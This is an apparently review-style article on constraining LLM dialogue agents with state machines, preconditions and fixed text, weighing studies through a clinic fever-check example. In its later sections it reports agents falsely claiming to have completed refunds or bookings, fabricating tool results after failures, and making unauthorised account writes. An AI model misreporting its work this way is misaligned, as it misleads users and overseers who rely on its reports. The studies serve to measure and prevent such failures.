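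In the support-ticket task, 43% of the errors involved looking up information wrongly or failing to look it up, and 14% came from changing an existing form when the user wanted a new one. Another 21% occurred when a user refused to give required information and the program could not continue. These errors look much like the repeated temperature question.

In *Controlled Yet Natural*, Al Owayyed, Denga and Brinkman (2025) added a language model to Lilobot, a Delft University of Technology program that plays a bullied child so that trainee counsellors for a Dutch children's helpline can practise. The original matched each message to an intent with a Rasa classifier. The language model now picks from the same list of intents, or answers "unknown" if none matches. On 12 messages containing 14 intents, the model found all 14, the classifier 12 and the median human coder 13. These differences are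 too small to establish much.

When no intent fits, the old Lilobot gives a stock line tied to the child's current goal, such as "I want you to call my school". The new one has the model generate a reply in the child's voice. Of 37 people who tried both versions, 26 preferred the new one, and fewer complained about its unnatural replies or abrupt endings. Generated replies suit a pretend child, whose words only have to be believable. If the clinic used the same fallback for unexpected medical questions, it would bring back the risk of hallucinated advice that the script was meant to remove.

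### Guiding a person who teaches a robot

*Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment* (Garcia, Cocola and Aceta, 2026) compared a state-based agent with a prompt-only agent. The program guides an operator through teaching a robot arm to move objects from one area to another. The operator starts a series, prepares the picking area, records one or more demonstrations and ends the series. At each turn the agent must choose one of six actions, including "no action" for when the operator is only asking a question.

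The prompt-only agent received the rules, the required order and some examples in a single prompt. The state-based agent called the language model twice. In the first call, the model identified the action the operator wanted. Code then checked whether the current state allowed that action, using a separate vision model where necessary to determine whether objects were in place. In the second call, the language model received the action, the result of the check and the state, and wrote the reply.

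The team tested six open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. They ran the two Qwen3 models both with and without "thinking", where the model writes out its reasoning first, for a total of eight configurations. Each configuration went through 166 turns in five scenarios, and a human reviewer judged the actions and replies. The table gives the share of correct actions in two of the scenarios. The vague inputs included short replies such as "I'm done" and some attempts at prompt injection.

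| Model | Vague input, prompt-only | Vague input, state-based | Uncertain operator, prompt-only | Uncertain operator, state-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 0.533 | 0.756 | 0.812 | 0.625 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.511 | 0.889 | 0.812 | 0.938 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.533 | 0.756 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| Qwen3 8B, thinking | 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| Qwen3 8B, no thinking | 0.778 | 0.867 | 0.562 | 0.875 |
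| Qwen3 14B, thinking | 0.933 | 0.889 | 0.938 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3 14B, no thinking | 0.578 | 0.867 | 0.875 | 0.812 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.875 | 0.938 |

With vague input, the state-based agent chose better in seven of eight configurations, and the average rose from 68% to 85%. With uncertain operators, the average rose only from 80% to 84%, and three configurations did worse. One of these was Qwen3 14B with thinking, which fell from 0.938 to 0.812. The published proportions imply 16 turns in that scenario, so the fall amounts to two turns. Garcia and colleagues suggest that a model's deliberation sometimes leads it away from the task's constraints, but two turns are too few to support a general claim about thinking models.

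Garcia and colleagues conclude that the state-based agent "consistently" did better, which is true of each model's average over the five scenarios, where the gains in action choice range from 0.01 to 0.30. In individual scenarios, it chose better in 29 of 40 comparisons, tied in 4 and did worse in 7. One of those seven was GPT-OSS 20B in long sessions, where its score fell from 0.931 to 0.828. The second model call added two to seven seconds per turn for most configurations and about 45 for GPT-OSS on the team's modest hardware. The models were small, and the researchers supplied the operators' lines.

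When operators were uncertain, LLaMA 3.2 3B, the smallest model, chose the right action in 10 of 16 turns with the state-based design, but the reviewer judged 15 of its 16 replies relevant. In at least five turns, therefore, the robot got the wrong command while the operator got a reply judged relevant. The reviewer judged relevance partly by whether the reply matched the chosen action, so a reply that matched a wrong action could still score well. An operator might find such an error harder to notice than a confused answer.

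### When the reader is wrong

In RoomLine, misunderstanding a turn did more than twice as much harm as failing to understand it. Language models reduce both kinds of error, but a model that nearly always produces a valid command may turn some failures to understand into misunderstandings. RoomLine could discard an interpretation with a low confidence score, whereas CALM relies on the model to identify unclear messages and issue Clarify. If the model issues StartFlow instead, the code runs the wrong flow without reporting an error and shows the user only text that a person approved.

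*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, September 2026) tested agents on managing a project over 44 messages while a user asked for steps out of order and changed the plan. Code tracked which steps were finished, blocked or cancelled. A model call, the matcher, worked out which step each message referred to, and a gate refused actions that broke the rules. A conversation counted as a success only if the agent got every step right.

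With standard wording, the matcher agreed with the script on every turn and the gated agent always succeeded. When another model reworded all the requests, agreement fell to about 97.6%, or roughly one misrouted message per conversation, and success fell to 78%. In the typical failure, the matcher misclassified a request for an unfinished step as a reference to a finished one. The code then wrongly reported the step to the agent as done, so the agent skipped it. An agent with only the transcript did not depend on the matcher, and its success rate did not fall significantly after the rewording. However, it succeeded only half the time, so the gate was still worthwhile despite its errors.

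Routing may also get harder as a system grows. When the flow descriptions no longer fit in the model's input, CALM first shortlists the flows most similar to the latest message, and the model can choose only from that shortlist. Bocklisch and colleagues report that a shortlist of 20 always contained the right flow in their experiments, but their banking assistant had only 14 flows, so a shortlist of that size would include them all.

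Zhang and colleagues recommend that a gate show the user which step it has chosen, and ask when it can't choose one. Confirming everything would be tiresome with a reader that is right more than nine times in ten, so it makes sense to confirm only where a mistake would be serious. Even then, confirmation can miss important information. If the clinic's chatbot replies, "I've noted 37°C. Is that right?", the patient who had a fever last night will truthfully say yes. A better question would ask about the highest reading since yesterday, but whoever writes the flow has to think of it.

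A developer can also stop a misreading from diverting the conversation. Rasa acknowledges in its documentation that an interruption may come from the assistant misinterpreting a message, and since version 3.12 it has let developers suppress interruptions at chosen steps. This would protect the fever check from an accidental interruption, but the assistant would also ignore a patient who really needed to change the subject.

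### Richer states than a list

CALM adds memory to a script by stacking flows. *Combining Information State Update, Harel Statecharts and LLMs* (Maraev, Berman and Larsson, 2025), by researchers in Gothenburg, makes the states richer by using two older ideas together, information state update and statecharts. David Harel introduced statecharts in 1987. They extend finite-state machines by letting states contain other states and letting several run in parallel. The paper's simplest example has three parts, for listening, speaking and choosing what to do, with two states each. A flat machine would need 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states to cover the combinations, while the statechart needs six. The saving grows quickly as designers add parts.

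The other idea is an information state, a structured record of the conversation. It separates facts that both sides have established from facts recorded only on the program's side, and it keeps a stack of open questions. Rules update the record. For example, when the program asks a question, one rule puts it on top of the stack, and other rules use the open questions to interpret an answer. To answer a question about which room a lecture is in, the program follows a plan in which it finds out the course, finds out the day and then looks up the room.

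This record could help prevent misreading, because the program can hold back a value until it and the user agree on it. In an example from Maraev and colleagues, a small statechart handles the exchange over how to spell a name, and the name enters the shared record only once both sides have settled on the spelling. They also propose using the language model before any conversation to draft plans that a developer can check. They have not yet tested the framework with users, so there are no figures to compare with CALM's. Two of the three researchers work at Talkamatic, which sells a related product.

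Zeng and Yan (2025), in *ADL*, argue that bots with rigid flow control "fall apart" when users get more freedom, and that developers should write most procedures in ordinary language for the model to follow, rather than in code. Their system still offers strict flows, which switch off and hand over to another part of the program when something unexpected happens. Zeng and Yan give no measurements to support their argument. It also applies less to CALM than to older scripts, because a CALM flow doesn't list what users may say.

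Rasa has moved partly in this direction. In late 2025 it added steps to CALM in which a model works without a fixed sequence, for customers who are comparing options or changing their minds (Rasa, 2025). By mid-2026 its website was advising developers to "let the model drive" and add order where they need it. According to Rasa's *Ordered blocks*, developers using the newer engine write most of a procedure as prose and put the steps that must happen in sequence into a block. The code enforces the order inside the block, but the language model decides when to enter it, so if the model misreads a message, the customer may never reach those steps.

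## Enforcing the order of steps while letting users digress

Developers have two main ways to make code enforce more of the order than Rasa's ordered blocks do. In step-by-step prompting, code gives the model only the instructions and tools for the current step. (A tool is an outside function the model can call, such as a customer lookup or a payment.) With preconditions, code gives the model the whole procedure and lets it attempt steps in any order, but rejects any action whose required earlier steps are incomplete.

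Suppose the catheter patient asks for drainage bags in the middle of the fever check. With step-by-step prompting, the model has no ordering tool during that step, so it can only ask the patient to wait. With preconditions, it can order the bags immediately, because the order doesn't depend on the patient's temperature. Code would intervene only if the model tried an action that does depend on it, such as booking a routine appointment for a patient who may need urgent care. Preconditions make digressions easier, but it is less clear which design keeps the steps in order more reliably.

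### One step at a time

Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, tested step-by-step prompting on JourneyBench, their set of 703 simulated customer service conversations about online shopping, loan applications and telecommunications. The procedure for each domain is a graph whose nodes are tasks, such as "risk assessment", with written instructions, a few tools and conditions for moving on. Code checks these conditions against tool results, so the model can't influence which branch is taken once a result is in. For example, code moves the conversation to one node if the risk tool returns "acceptable" and to another if it returns "high".

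The researchers compared two agents, with GPT-4o playing the customer. The prompt-only agent received the entire graph as text, with the branches written as if-then statements, and had access to all the tools throughout. The scaffolded agent received one node at a time. After each tool call, code evaluated the conditions, and it replaced the instructions and tools whenever the agent moved to a new node.

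Their measure, the User Journey Coverage Score, starts from a list of the tool calls that the procedure requires in a given conversation:

conversation score = correct parameter values ÷ expected parameter values, if the agent made exactly the listed calls in the listed order

conversation score = 0, otherwise

The final score is the average over all conversations. Suppose a loan application requires three calls with two parameters each. An agent that makes the three calls in order and gets five of the six values right scores 5/6, or 0.83. An agent that gets all six values right but makes one extra call scores 0.

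Balaji and colleagues ran each procedure under three conditions: everything worked, a tool failed, or the customer lacked a piece of required information. For the last two, they removed from the list any calls that could no longer go ahead.

| Model | All goes well, prompt-only | All goes well, scaffold | Tool fails, prompt-only | Tool fails, scaffold | Information missing, prompt-only | Information missing, scaffold |
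|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.309 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.326 | 0.816 | 0.263 | 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 | 0.504 | 0.285 | 0.776 | 0.240 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 | 0.311 | 0.264 | 0.345 | 0.256 | 0.332 |

The scaffold made no difference to GPT-4o when all went well, but it helped a lot when a tool failed or information was missing. Averaged over the three domains, the smaller GPT-4o-mini with the scaffold (0.649) beat GPT-4o without it (0.564).

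Much of this gain follows from the design. Under this score, the right move after a failure is to stop, and an agent without the next node's tools can hardly do anything else. With the scaffold, three of the four models scored higher when a tool failed than when everything worked, presumably because they had fewer calls to get right. Stopping the agent this way is a benefit when carrying on would cause harm, such as approving a loan without a risk assessment, but it doesn't mean the model made better decisions.

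In one pair of conversations, a server error prevents the agent from verifying a telecommunications customer, who then asks whether there is an outage in their area. The prompt-only GPT-4o checks and reports an outage. The scaffolded GPT-4o-mini replies that it doesn't have the tools to check. Balaji and colleagues count GPT-4o's reply as a violation, because their procedure requires verification before an outage check. But an outage affecting a whole district is hardly private information, and it may be the reason the customer got in touch. The fault lies mainly in the procedure, which the scaffold enforced as written.

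A score that gives zero for any extra tool call can't reward flexibility. In another example, a customer says they are salaried, then corrects this to self-employed after the agent has recorded it. The scaffolded agent handles the correction well by calling the same tool again, which the current step still allows. But if the list of expected calls included that call only once, the conversation would score 0. A mistake noticed after the agent had moved to the next node would be harder to correct, because the graphs contain no paths back to earlier nodes.

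The simulated customers rarely tested how agents handle digressions. Their instructions set out the planned journey and included the line "Do not veer off-topic." JourneyBench therefore measures how well agents follow a procedure with cooperative customers, and it can't show whether step-by-step prompting makes agents brittle again.

The simulated customers also made mistakes. One had no payment method to give but made up "credit card" when the agent asked, and the order went ahead. Errors like this can lower an agent's score even when the agent did nothing wrong, which may partly explain why GPT-4o scored only 0.530 when information was missing. Both designs also let through some wrong values. In one loan conversation, the customer gave a credit score of 720 and GPT-4o reported it as 700, the example value in the tool's description.

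All four researchers work at Observe.AI, which uses this design to handle more than 6,000 calls a day in its clients' contact centres, so they had a commercial interest in the result. The models they tested are now well out of date.

### When code loses track of the step

Step-by-step prompting works only if the code can track which step the conversation has reached. In JourneyBench, the code determines this from tool results, but in a less orderly conversation it may have to rely on a guess. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026) used 97 simulated banking tasks and five models to test the effect of such guesses.

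Their state machine divided each conversation into phases such as triage, identity verification, planning, execution and confirmation. Each phase had its own instruction and set of tools. When a conversation entered the execution phase, code checked whether the agent had verified the customer's identity and, if not, sent the conversation back. This was supposed to prevent unauthorised writes, meaning changes made to the bank's records before the agent has verified the customer.

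When the agents had all the relevant bank documents in their prompts, the state machine significantly lowered task success for four of the five models. When they had to search for the documents, success was low for every agent, and the state machine significantly lowered it for only one model. With the documents supplied, the state machine reduced DeepSeek-V4-Pro's success from 46% to 20%, while unauthorised writes remained about as common. The identity check applied to a phase and not to the write itself, so a write could get past it if code had placed the conversation in the wrong phase.

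Lim and colleagues then removed the phases, gave the model all its tools back and enforced the same rule by having code intercept any write that came before a successful identity check. They tested this version on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised write | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | 46.2% | 4.3% | $0.009 |
| State machine with phases | 20.0% | 4.4% | $0.016 |
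| Precondition on each write | 49.0% | 0.0% | $0.022 |

None of the 467 writes went through before verification. The small rise in completed tasks is too small to distinguish from chance, as each agent attempted each task only once. The cost more than doubled, partly because some conversations became longer. Still, the precondition enforced the order of steps, as the state machine was supposed to, without the state machine's drop in success.

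This is strong evidence against this particular state machine but weaker evidence against step-by-step prompting in general, because the machine also had a task queue, retry limits and rules about when the model had to call a tool, any of which might have hurt performance. The machine did reduce unauthorised writes by Claude Haiku 4.5, the model most prone to them, from 41.7% of tasks to 11.7%. But Haiku's success rate also fell, from 25.0% to 5.3%.

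Lim and colleagues also argue from theory that taking options away from an agent can't improve the best result it could achieve, so restrictions help only by preventing mistakes. This would explain why GPT-4o gained nothing in JourneyBench when all went well.

Rates of unauthorised writes also depend on which model plays the customer. Without a scaffold, Qwen3.5-Flash made such writes in 32.0% of tasks when a weak model played the customer and in 10.4% when a stronger one did. Lim and colleagues explain that the weak model did less to advance the identity check, so more conversations reached a write without that check. A developer therefore can't safely compare rates from two studies that used different simulated customers.

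### Preconditions in a hospital booking

Shi, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *FlowAgent*, built a whole system on preconditions. Their main example is a service for booking hospital appointments. Besides a written description of the procedure, the developer supplies a list of what must come before each step:

| Step | What must come first |
|---|---|
| Check that the hospital exists | Nothing |
| Check that it has the department | Hospital check |
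| Look up free appointments | Department check |
| Register the appointment | Appointment lookup |
| Tell the patient the result | Registration |
| Ask the patient for information | Nothing |
| Answer a side question | Nothing |

Code uses this list twice in each decision. Before the model decides, code works out which steps still have unmet preconditions and passes this to the model as non-binding advice. After the model proposes a tool call or a reply, code checks the proposal against the list. If a precondition is unmet, code rejects the proposal and returns the reason, and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

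A patient can switch from Hospital A to Hospital B because the list doesn't stop the model from going back to check another hospital. If a patient says, "Just tell me the result of the appointment," before there is one, the model may make up a confirmation, but the code blocks it because the registration step hasn't happened.

The patient can ask a side question at any time, because answering one has no preconditions. Supporting these questions takes a single entry in the list, with no extra states or transitions. Unlike CALM's stack, the list doesn't store a place to return to, so the model has to return to the booking without that record.

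However, the list names steps but not the values used in them, so a check of Hospital A appears to satisfy the precondition for looking up appointments at Hospital B. Under the written procedure, the model should check again, but the precondition would not force it to. A stricter rule would require a check of the hospital the patient wants to book.

Preconditions can also be too strict. Shi and colleagues give a short and a full version of the flow. In the short version, the model can recommend other hospitals only after trying to register an appointment, while in the full version it only needs to have checked the department. If a patient asks early on whether another hospital has an earlier appointment, the full version lets the model look for one, but code enforcing the short version would reject the attempt.

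### FlowAgent's off-script tests

Unlike Balaji and colleagues, Shi and colleagues deliberately sent their simulated users off-script, in three ways:

- Intent switching: the user changes a request or a detail, or cancels.
- Procedure jumping: the user skips a step or goes back to an earlier one.
- Irrelevant answering: the user avoids the agent's question, for example by changing the subject or asking a question in return.

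GPT-4o-mini played the users, and GPT-4 Turbo judged whether the users had achieved their main goals. The researchers compared FlowAgent with three versions of ReAct, a prompt-only method in which the model writes a thought before each action. One version presented the procedure in ordinary language, one as code and one as a flowchart. The table shows success rates for GPT-4o with FlowAgent and with the ordinary-language version of ReAct, which was the best of the three in every dataset when users stayed on script.

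| Dataset | FlowAgent, on-script | FlowAgent, off-script | Prompt-only, on-script | Prompt-only, off-script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 67.72% | 32.01% | 62.50% | 18.03% |
| STAR | 42.78% | 10.21% | 40.17% | 4.55% |
| SGD | 32.79% | 7.16% | 34.62% | 3.31% |

When users went off-script, FlowAgent lost 53% of its successes on the in-house data and more than 75% on the two public datasets. These figures contradict Shi and colleagues' claim that it "exhibits only a slight decline." The prompt-only agent lost more, between 71% and 90%, so preconditions probably help. But FlowAgent is still brittle, because it fails two in three users who change their minds or skip a step.

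The phrase better fits another measure, task progress, which is based on how many sub-tasks the agent starts and completes. On the in-house data, FlowAgent's task progress fell by about 10 points, from 85.12% to 75.20%, but the prompt-only agent's fell by only about 8, from 80.33% to 72.20%. On the public datasets, FlowAgent's fell by about 28 points.

In a separate test, Shi and colleagues gave the agents a correct conversation up to a certain point and judged only the next reply. With the model Qwen2-72B and the in-house data, FlowAgent passed 68.35% of ordinary turns and 71.67% of off-script turns. In whole conversations, the same combination had a success rate of 44.32% on-script and 30.20% off-script. Shi and colleagues point out that off-script turns often involve fewer conditions and tool calls, which makes them easier to answer. Finishing the task afterwards seems to be harder, because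 in a whole conversation the agent has to build on its own earlier replies, including any mistakes.

The comparison with the prompt-only agents isn't entirely fair. Those agents were instructed to apologise when a user asked something outside the given procedures, while FlowAgent was instructed to respond to irrelevant questions in a way that kept the conversation fluent. Some of FlowAgent's advantage may come from this instruction rather than the preconditions. Shi and colleagues also criticise rule-based products such as Coze and Dify as inflexible, but they didn't test any, so their results can't show how much flexibility a developer gains by switching from a script to preconditions.

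The researchers also ran the off-script test without some of the controls. Removing the check after each decision lowered success on the in-house data only from 57.26% to 55.71%, but removing the advance advice as well lowered it to 43.75%. The pattern was similar on STAR, but on SGD the check after the decision mattered more. These numbers deserve some caution because the starting figure doesn't match the 32.01% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If they are roughly right, most of the benefit in two of the three datasets came from telling the model in advance what it couldn't do yet. The later check may still be useful for stopping forbidden steps, but Shi and colleagues don't report how many it stopped.

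A conversation can continue smoothly after a tool call is rejected. *Tool Attention Is All You Need* (2026) describes a gate that rejects calls to tools that are currently unavailable, including tools whose preconditions haven't been met. The gate rejected a call on 2.3% of turns. In 78% of these cases the model chose an available tool on its next turn, and in the rest it asked the user for clarification. Users therefore had to answer an extra question on about one turn in 200.

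### What code can guarantee

*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general argument for keeping the order of steps in code. A programming language executes loops and branches exactly as written, whereas a language model's choice of the next step is probabilistic, like the rest of its output. Putting a rule in the prompt makes the model more likely to follow it but can't guarantee that it will. They conclude that developers can enforce a rule only if they don't rely on the model to follow it.

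They add that small error rates build up over a long task. If the model makes each of n decisions correctly with probability p, and the errors are independent, then:

P(no errors) = pⁿ

If a task takes 50 decisions, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time completes the task without an error in about 61% of cases. At 99.9%, it does so in about 95% of cases. A more accurate model makes an error much less likely but doesn't rule it out.

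This calculation assumes that errors are never corrected, but the agent or the user may notice a mistake and fix it. Whether the remaining risk justifies a scaffold also depends on how much harm an error would do. A one-in-20 chance of skipping a step matters far more if the step is a fever check than if it is a satisfaction survey. Qi and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with a known structure and accept that open-ended research or brainstorming may go better when the model controls the process.

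Even in their design, the model makes some of the judgements that determine what the code does, such as whether a check has passed. A guarantee about the order of steps is therefore only as reliable as those judgements, as the matcher's errors in Zhang and colleagues' test showed.

Some facts can be checked without relying on the model's interpretation of the user's message. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates that look up the relevant database records before an agent changes anything, for example to check whether an airline's rules allow a customer to cancel a reservation. Rephrasing the request can't change those records. But the clinic has no database entry for tonight's temperature, so its precondition has to rely on the number the model extracted from the patient's message.

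Consent is another fact that usually exists only in the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) criticises guards that examine a proposed action without the surrounding dialogue, and uses a second language model to judge the action in context. The second model brings back some of the uncertainty that the code was meant to remove. For simple consent, a developer could avoid this by requiring the customer to press a button, which code can record directly.

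*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) points out that checking actions also doesn't help in troubleshooting procedures where the agent only gives instructions. Bad medical advice, likewise, can do harm without changing any record. FlowAgent partly deals with this by treating "tell the patient the result" as a step with its own precondition. The model must try to register the appointment before it reports the outcome, but it can still report the outcome incorrectly. The full version of the flow has separate messages for success and failure, and neither has a precondition.

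The step for side questions leaves the largest gap. It must always be available to be useful, and the preconditions don't restrict what the model says there. If a patient asked about fever as a side question, the model could give the invented threshold of 39°C without breaking any rule about order.

Preconditions also don't ensure that a step ever happens. If the agent must not book a routine appointment before the fever check, it can follow that rule by doing neither. The patient could order bags, ask about opening hours and leave without giving a temperature. Step-by-step prompting is better here, because the agent has nothing else to do until the check is finished. A clinic could therefore use a strict sequence for the few questions that rule out an emergency and preconditions for everything else.

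### The labour of writing flows

Either way, someone has to write the procedure. Agrawal, Uppuluri and colleagues (2024) tried to automate this in *Dialog Flow Induction for Constrainable LLM-Based Chatbots*. In the simpler version of their method, GPT-4 receives only the name of a domain, such as restaurant reservations, and drafts a flowchart of what the user and the chatbot might do. GPT-4 then checks the draft for gaps, vague labels and repetition, and proposes changes, which an ordinary program makes. Finally, GPT-4 repairs dead ends and other structural errors.

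The fuller version also uses real conversations. Software groups similar messages, GPT-4 labels each group, and the labels and some sample conversations guide a new draft. GPT-4 then merges this draft with the one based on the name alone.

Five computer science students rated the flows for 24 domains. On a scale from 20 to 100, the fuller version scored 93.0 for how well it covered the domain and the simpler version 90.7. Agrawal and colleagues also checked whether the flows allowed the transitions between consecutive chatbot messages in conversations they had set aside. Even the fuller version allowed only 33.1% of these transitions in one collection and 43.0% in the other.

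The students may have rated the flows highly because the flows looked sensible, which is easier to judge than whether they match what people do. Some mismatches may also be errors by the small language model that assigned each message to a place in the flow. Even so, a chatbot that strictly followed one of these flows would probably have to reject many moves that people make in ordinary conversations. Agrawal and colleagues didn't build such a chatbot, so we don't know how users would fare with it.

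Balaji and colleagues also generated their graphs with a language model. It produced ten in under an hour, and they estimate that experts would have needed weeks. Five contact-centre workers then reviewed each graph for logic, coherence and suitable difficulty, and all five approved four of the ten. That is a good result for an hour's work, but the graphs described invented businesses, so the reviewers only had to decide whether a procedure was plausible. A real clinic needs a flow that matches its own rules, and a plausible flow with two steps in the wrong order could be dangerous.

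Companies often already have a written policy, and several research groups have tried to turn these policies into preconditions and other checks. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025) generate code that checks each action before it goes ahead. According to *NOMOS* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, Zwerdling and colleagues' system rewrites the code until it passes tests based on examples, written by a language model, of permitted and forbidden behaviour.

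Code produced this way can be too strict at first. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a language model wrote code to check database changes against an airline's policy, and the code wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct changes. The researchers then showed the model up to 16 of the flagged changes, along with the records the code had read, and let it revise the code once. The false alarm rate fell to 1.4% on new tasks.

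This kind of repair finds rules that are too strict, because their false alarms appear in the logs. A rule the model left out raises no alarm, so the clinic would still need a nurse to compare the finished checks with its policy line by line.

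## Which kinds of invented advice a scaffold can stop

A system can take every step in the right order and still give bad advice. Whether a scaffold prevents this depends on what is wrong with the advice and on how the system produces its words.

### Four errors

An invented fact is a statement about the world that is false or that the system's sources don't support, such as a fever threshold of 39°C that no clinic set. An invented action is a false claim that the system has done something, such as "I've told your nurse" when no message went out. Misrouted advice is correct for some cases, but the system has mistaken the user's case for one of them. Premature advice comes before the system has asked a question whose answer could change the advice.

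The error is often not visible in the wording alone. "You can stay at home tonight" is good advice for a patient without a fever. The same advice is misrouted if the patient reported 38.5°C last night and the program recorded only today's 37°C, and premature if the program never asked for a temperature.

Code can detect invented actions more easily than the other errors. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the agent's own tool records already contain the evidence against a false claim of completion, while judging an ordinary hallucination requires the input or knowledge of the world.

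Such claims are common when agents fail. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer service conversations with models from eight families. In 1,730 of them, the database did not reach the required state. In 616 of those failures (36%, or about 6% of all conversations), the agent claimed success in its last message, for example by confirming a refund that was not in the database. The share of failures with a false claim of success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

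Advani found these false claims by searching the last message for phrases such as "successfully", and a manual check of 100 confirmed 92. The count may still include agents that took the wrong action but reported it truthfully. In telecommunications tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, only 3% of failures ended with a false claim, compared with nearly half in airline and retail tasks. The customer's ability to check may explain the difference, but Advani treats this explanation as tentative because only one domain had this feature.

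Asking another model to read the transcript helped little. The best judge Advani tried would pick out a conversation with a false claim from one with a real success 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An invented action can also lead to real actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a payment button, reported a confirmation box that never appeared, and then created calendar events from reservation details it had never seen.

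Developers can prevent many of these errors without a script by making failures obvious to the model. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), when a tool failed, agents asserted a value it had not returned, or made up a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's output marked the call as failed. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state for the agent to report cut the rate about tenfold.

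A prompt can also reduce premature advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested three models on four medical cases. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. With an instruction in the prompt to ask questions first, no first reply gave such advice. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but the change is large for one instruction.

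Such instructions can have side effects. In the psychiatric cases of *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), most models diagnosed too early under a neutral prompt. At the first stage, GPT-5.4 asked for more information in only about a quarter of the cases that called for it, though Claude Opus 4.6 did so in more than half. A prompt that allowed models to hold back made premature diagnoses much rarer, but in many cases the models then never gave a diagnosis.

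### Fixed text

Fixed text stops a program from inventing facts, but the program can still repeat its writers' mistakes. *Self-initiated humour protocol*, a pilot study of a chatbot that teaches people to use humour, describes its rule-based program as "guaranteed to be non-toxic and non-hallucinating". Because the program followed fixed rules, it could not hold an open-ended conversation, and several participants said they would have preferred a language model.

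That guarantee rules out new sentences, but the program can still show a prewritten sentence in the wrong situation. For example, "Your appointment is booked" reports an invented action if the program displays it before the booking tool has confirmed success. To prevent this, the developer has to make the program show that message only after the tool confirms success, and a separate message if the booking fails.

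Fixed text does not prevent misrouting, as Tessa's misplaced praise showed. Fixed text alone doesn't prevent premature advice either. A fixed order of steps does, but only by making the program ask the questions that somebody put in the flow before it gives advice. Suppose the catheter patient has taken paracetamol, which can lower a fever, and reports 37.5°C. If the flow has no question about medicines, the program will reassure the patient too soon, even if it follows every step correctly.

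### Fixed text reworded by a model

Fixed text sounds mechanical, especially when repeated, so some developers have a model reword it. Rasa's *Contextual Response Rephraser* gives the model the approved text, the customer's latest message and, by default, a summary of the conversation from another model call. The model returns a reworded version, which doesn't change how the code moves through the flow.

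This makes invented facts possible again. Rasa warns that the model will sometimes "slightly alter the meaning of the original template" and that lists may lose their structure. A lower temperature, which reduces how much the wording varies, makes a change of meaning less likely. Customers' messages are part of the prompt, so prompt injection can also change the result.

Smaller models seem to be worse at rewording. In tests for Rasa's *Smaller LLMs, Smarter Costs* (2025), they often added reasoning or detail that could change the original meaning, particularly in long conversations with several requests and many facts. Rasa advises developers to limit rewording to places that need it, such as small talk. This advice is more credible because Rasa sells the feature.

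*Finite State Machine–Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation Improves Expert-Rated Acceptability* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for cancer patients with a catheter in a vein, including a fever check with a 38°C threshold. A separate model call rewrites every reply in patient-friendly language, including those from the state machines, so a nurse can approve the message in each state without seeing the wording a patient will read.

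A safer design would keep the instruction and its number fixed and let the model write only an opening line. Code could also check that the reworded text still contains "38°C", but this check would miss a sentence that keeps the number and gets the rule wrong, such as "come in if you're still at 38°C after a few days".

The model could also invent an action, perhaps by softening "Call your nurse" into "Your nurse will call you". When the program selects the wrong advice, rewording doesn't correct it and may make the error harder to notice. For example, a reply that mentions the patient's shivering sounds as though the program took it into account, even if the code can't record it.

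### Free generation within a state

A developer can also let the model write the whole reply, using instructions for the current state and passages from a document store. The quality of the documents matters a great deal here. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, put 62 questions about cancer to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The models worked from the website of Japan's national cancer information service, from Google results, or from no documents.

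Without documents, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each hallucinated in about 40% of their answers. When given the cancer service's pages, GPT-4 gave no hallucinated answers and GPT-3.5 gave two. But GPT-4 then answered only 22 of the 62 questions. It rightly declined all 31 questions that the website didn't cover, but it also declined 9 of the 31 that the website did cover.

When a system declines this often, it helps to count errors per answer as well as per question. With Google results, GPT-4 gave 30 answers, and 8 contained hallucinations, which is 13% of the questions but 27% of the answers. So when GPT-4 did answer with Google results, it was not much safer than with no documents.

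This test had no dialogue states. A state could help by limiting the search to the fever leaflet during the fever check. It could also add an instruction to ask for a temperature and offer no advice yet. But the model may not follow the instruction, and it can still draw on its training.

The table applies all three ways of writing replies to the fever check, assuming that code controls the order of steps in each case.

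| Error | Example | Fixed text | Reworded text | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | "A fever starts at 39°C" | Stopped, if the author had the right number | Possible, if rewording changes the rule | Less likely with a good leaflet, but possible |
| Invented action | "I've told your nurse", but no alert went out | Stopped, if code waits for the alert to succeed | Possible, if the model adds it | Possible |
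| Misrouted advice | Patient with 38.5°C last night hears that all is well | Not stopped | Not stopped | Sometimes caught, if the model sees the original message |
| Premature advice | Reassurance with no question about paracetamol | Stopped only for questions in the flow | Stopped only for questions in the flow, and the model may add advice | Model may ask unprompted, or advise too soon |

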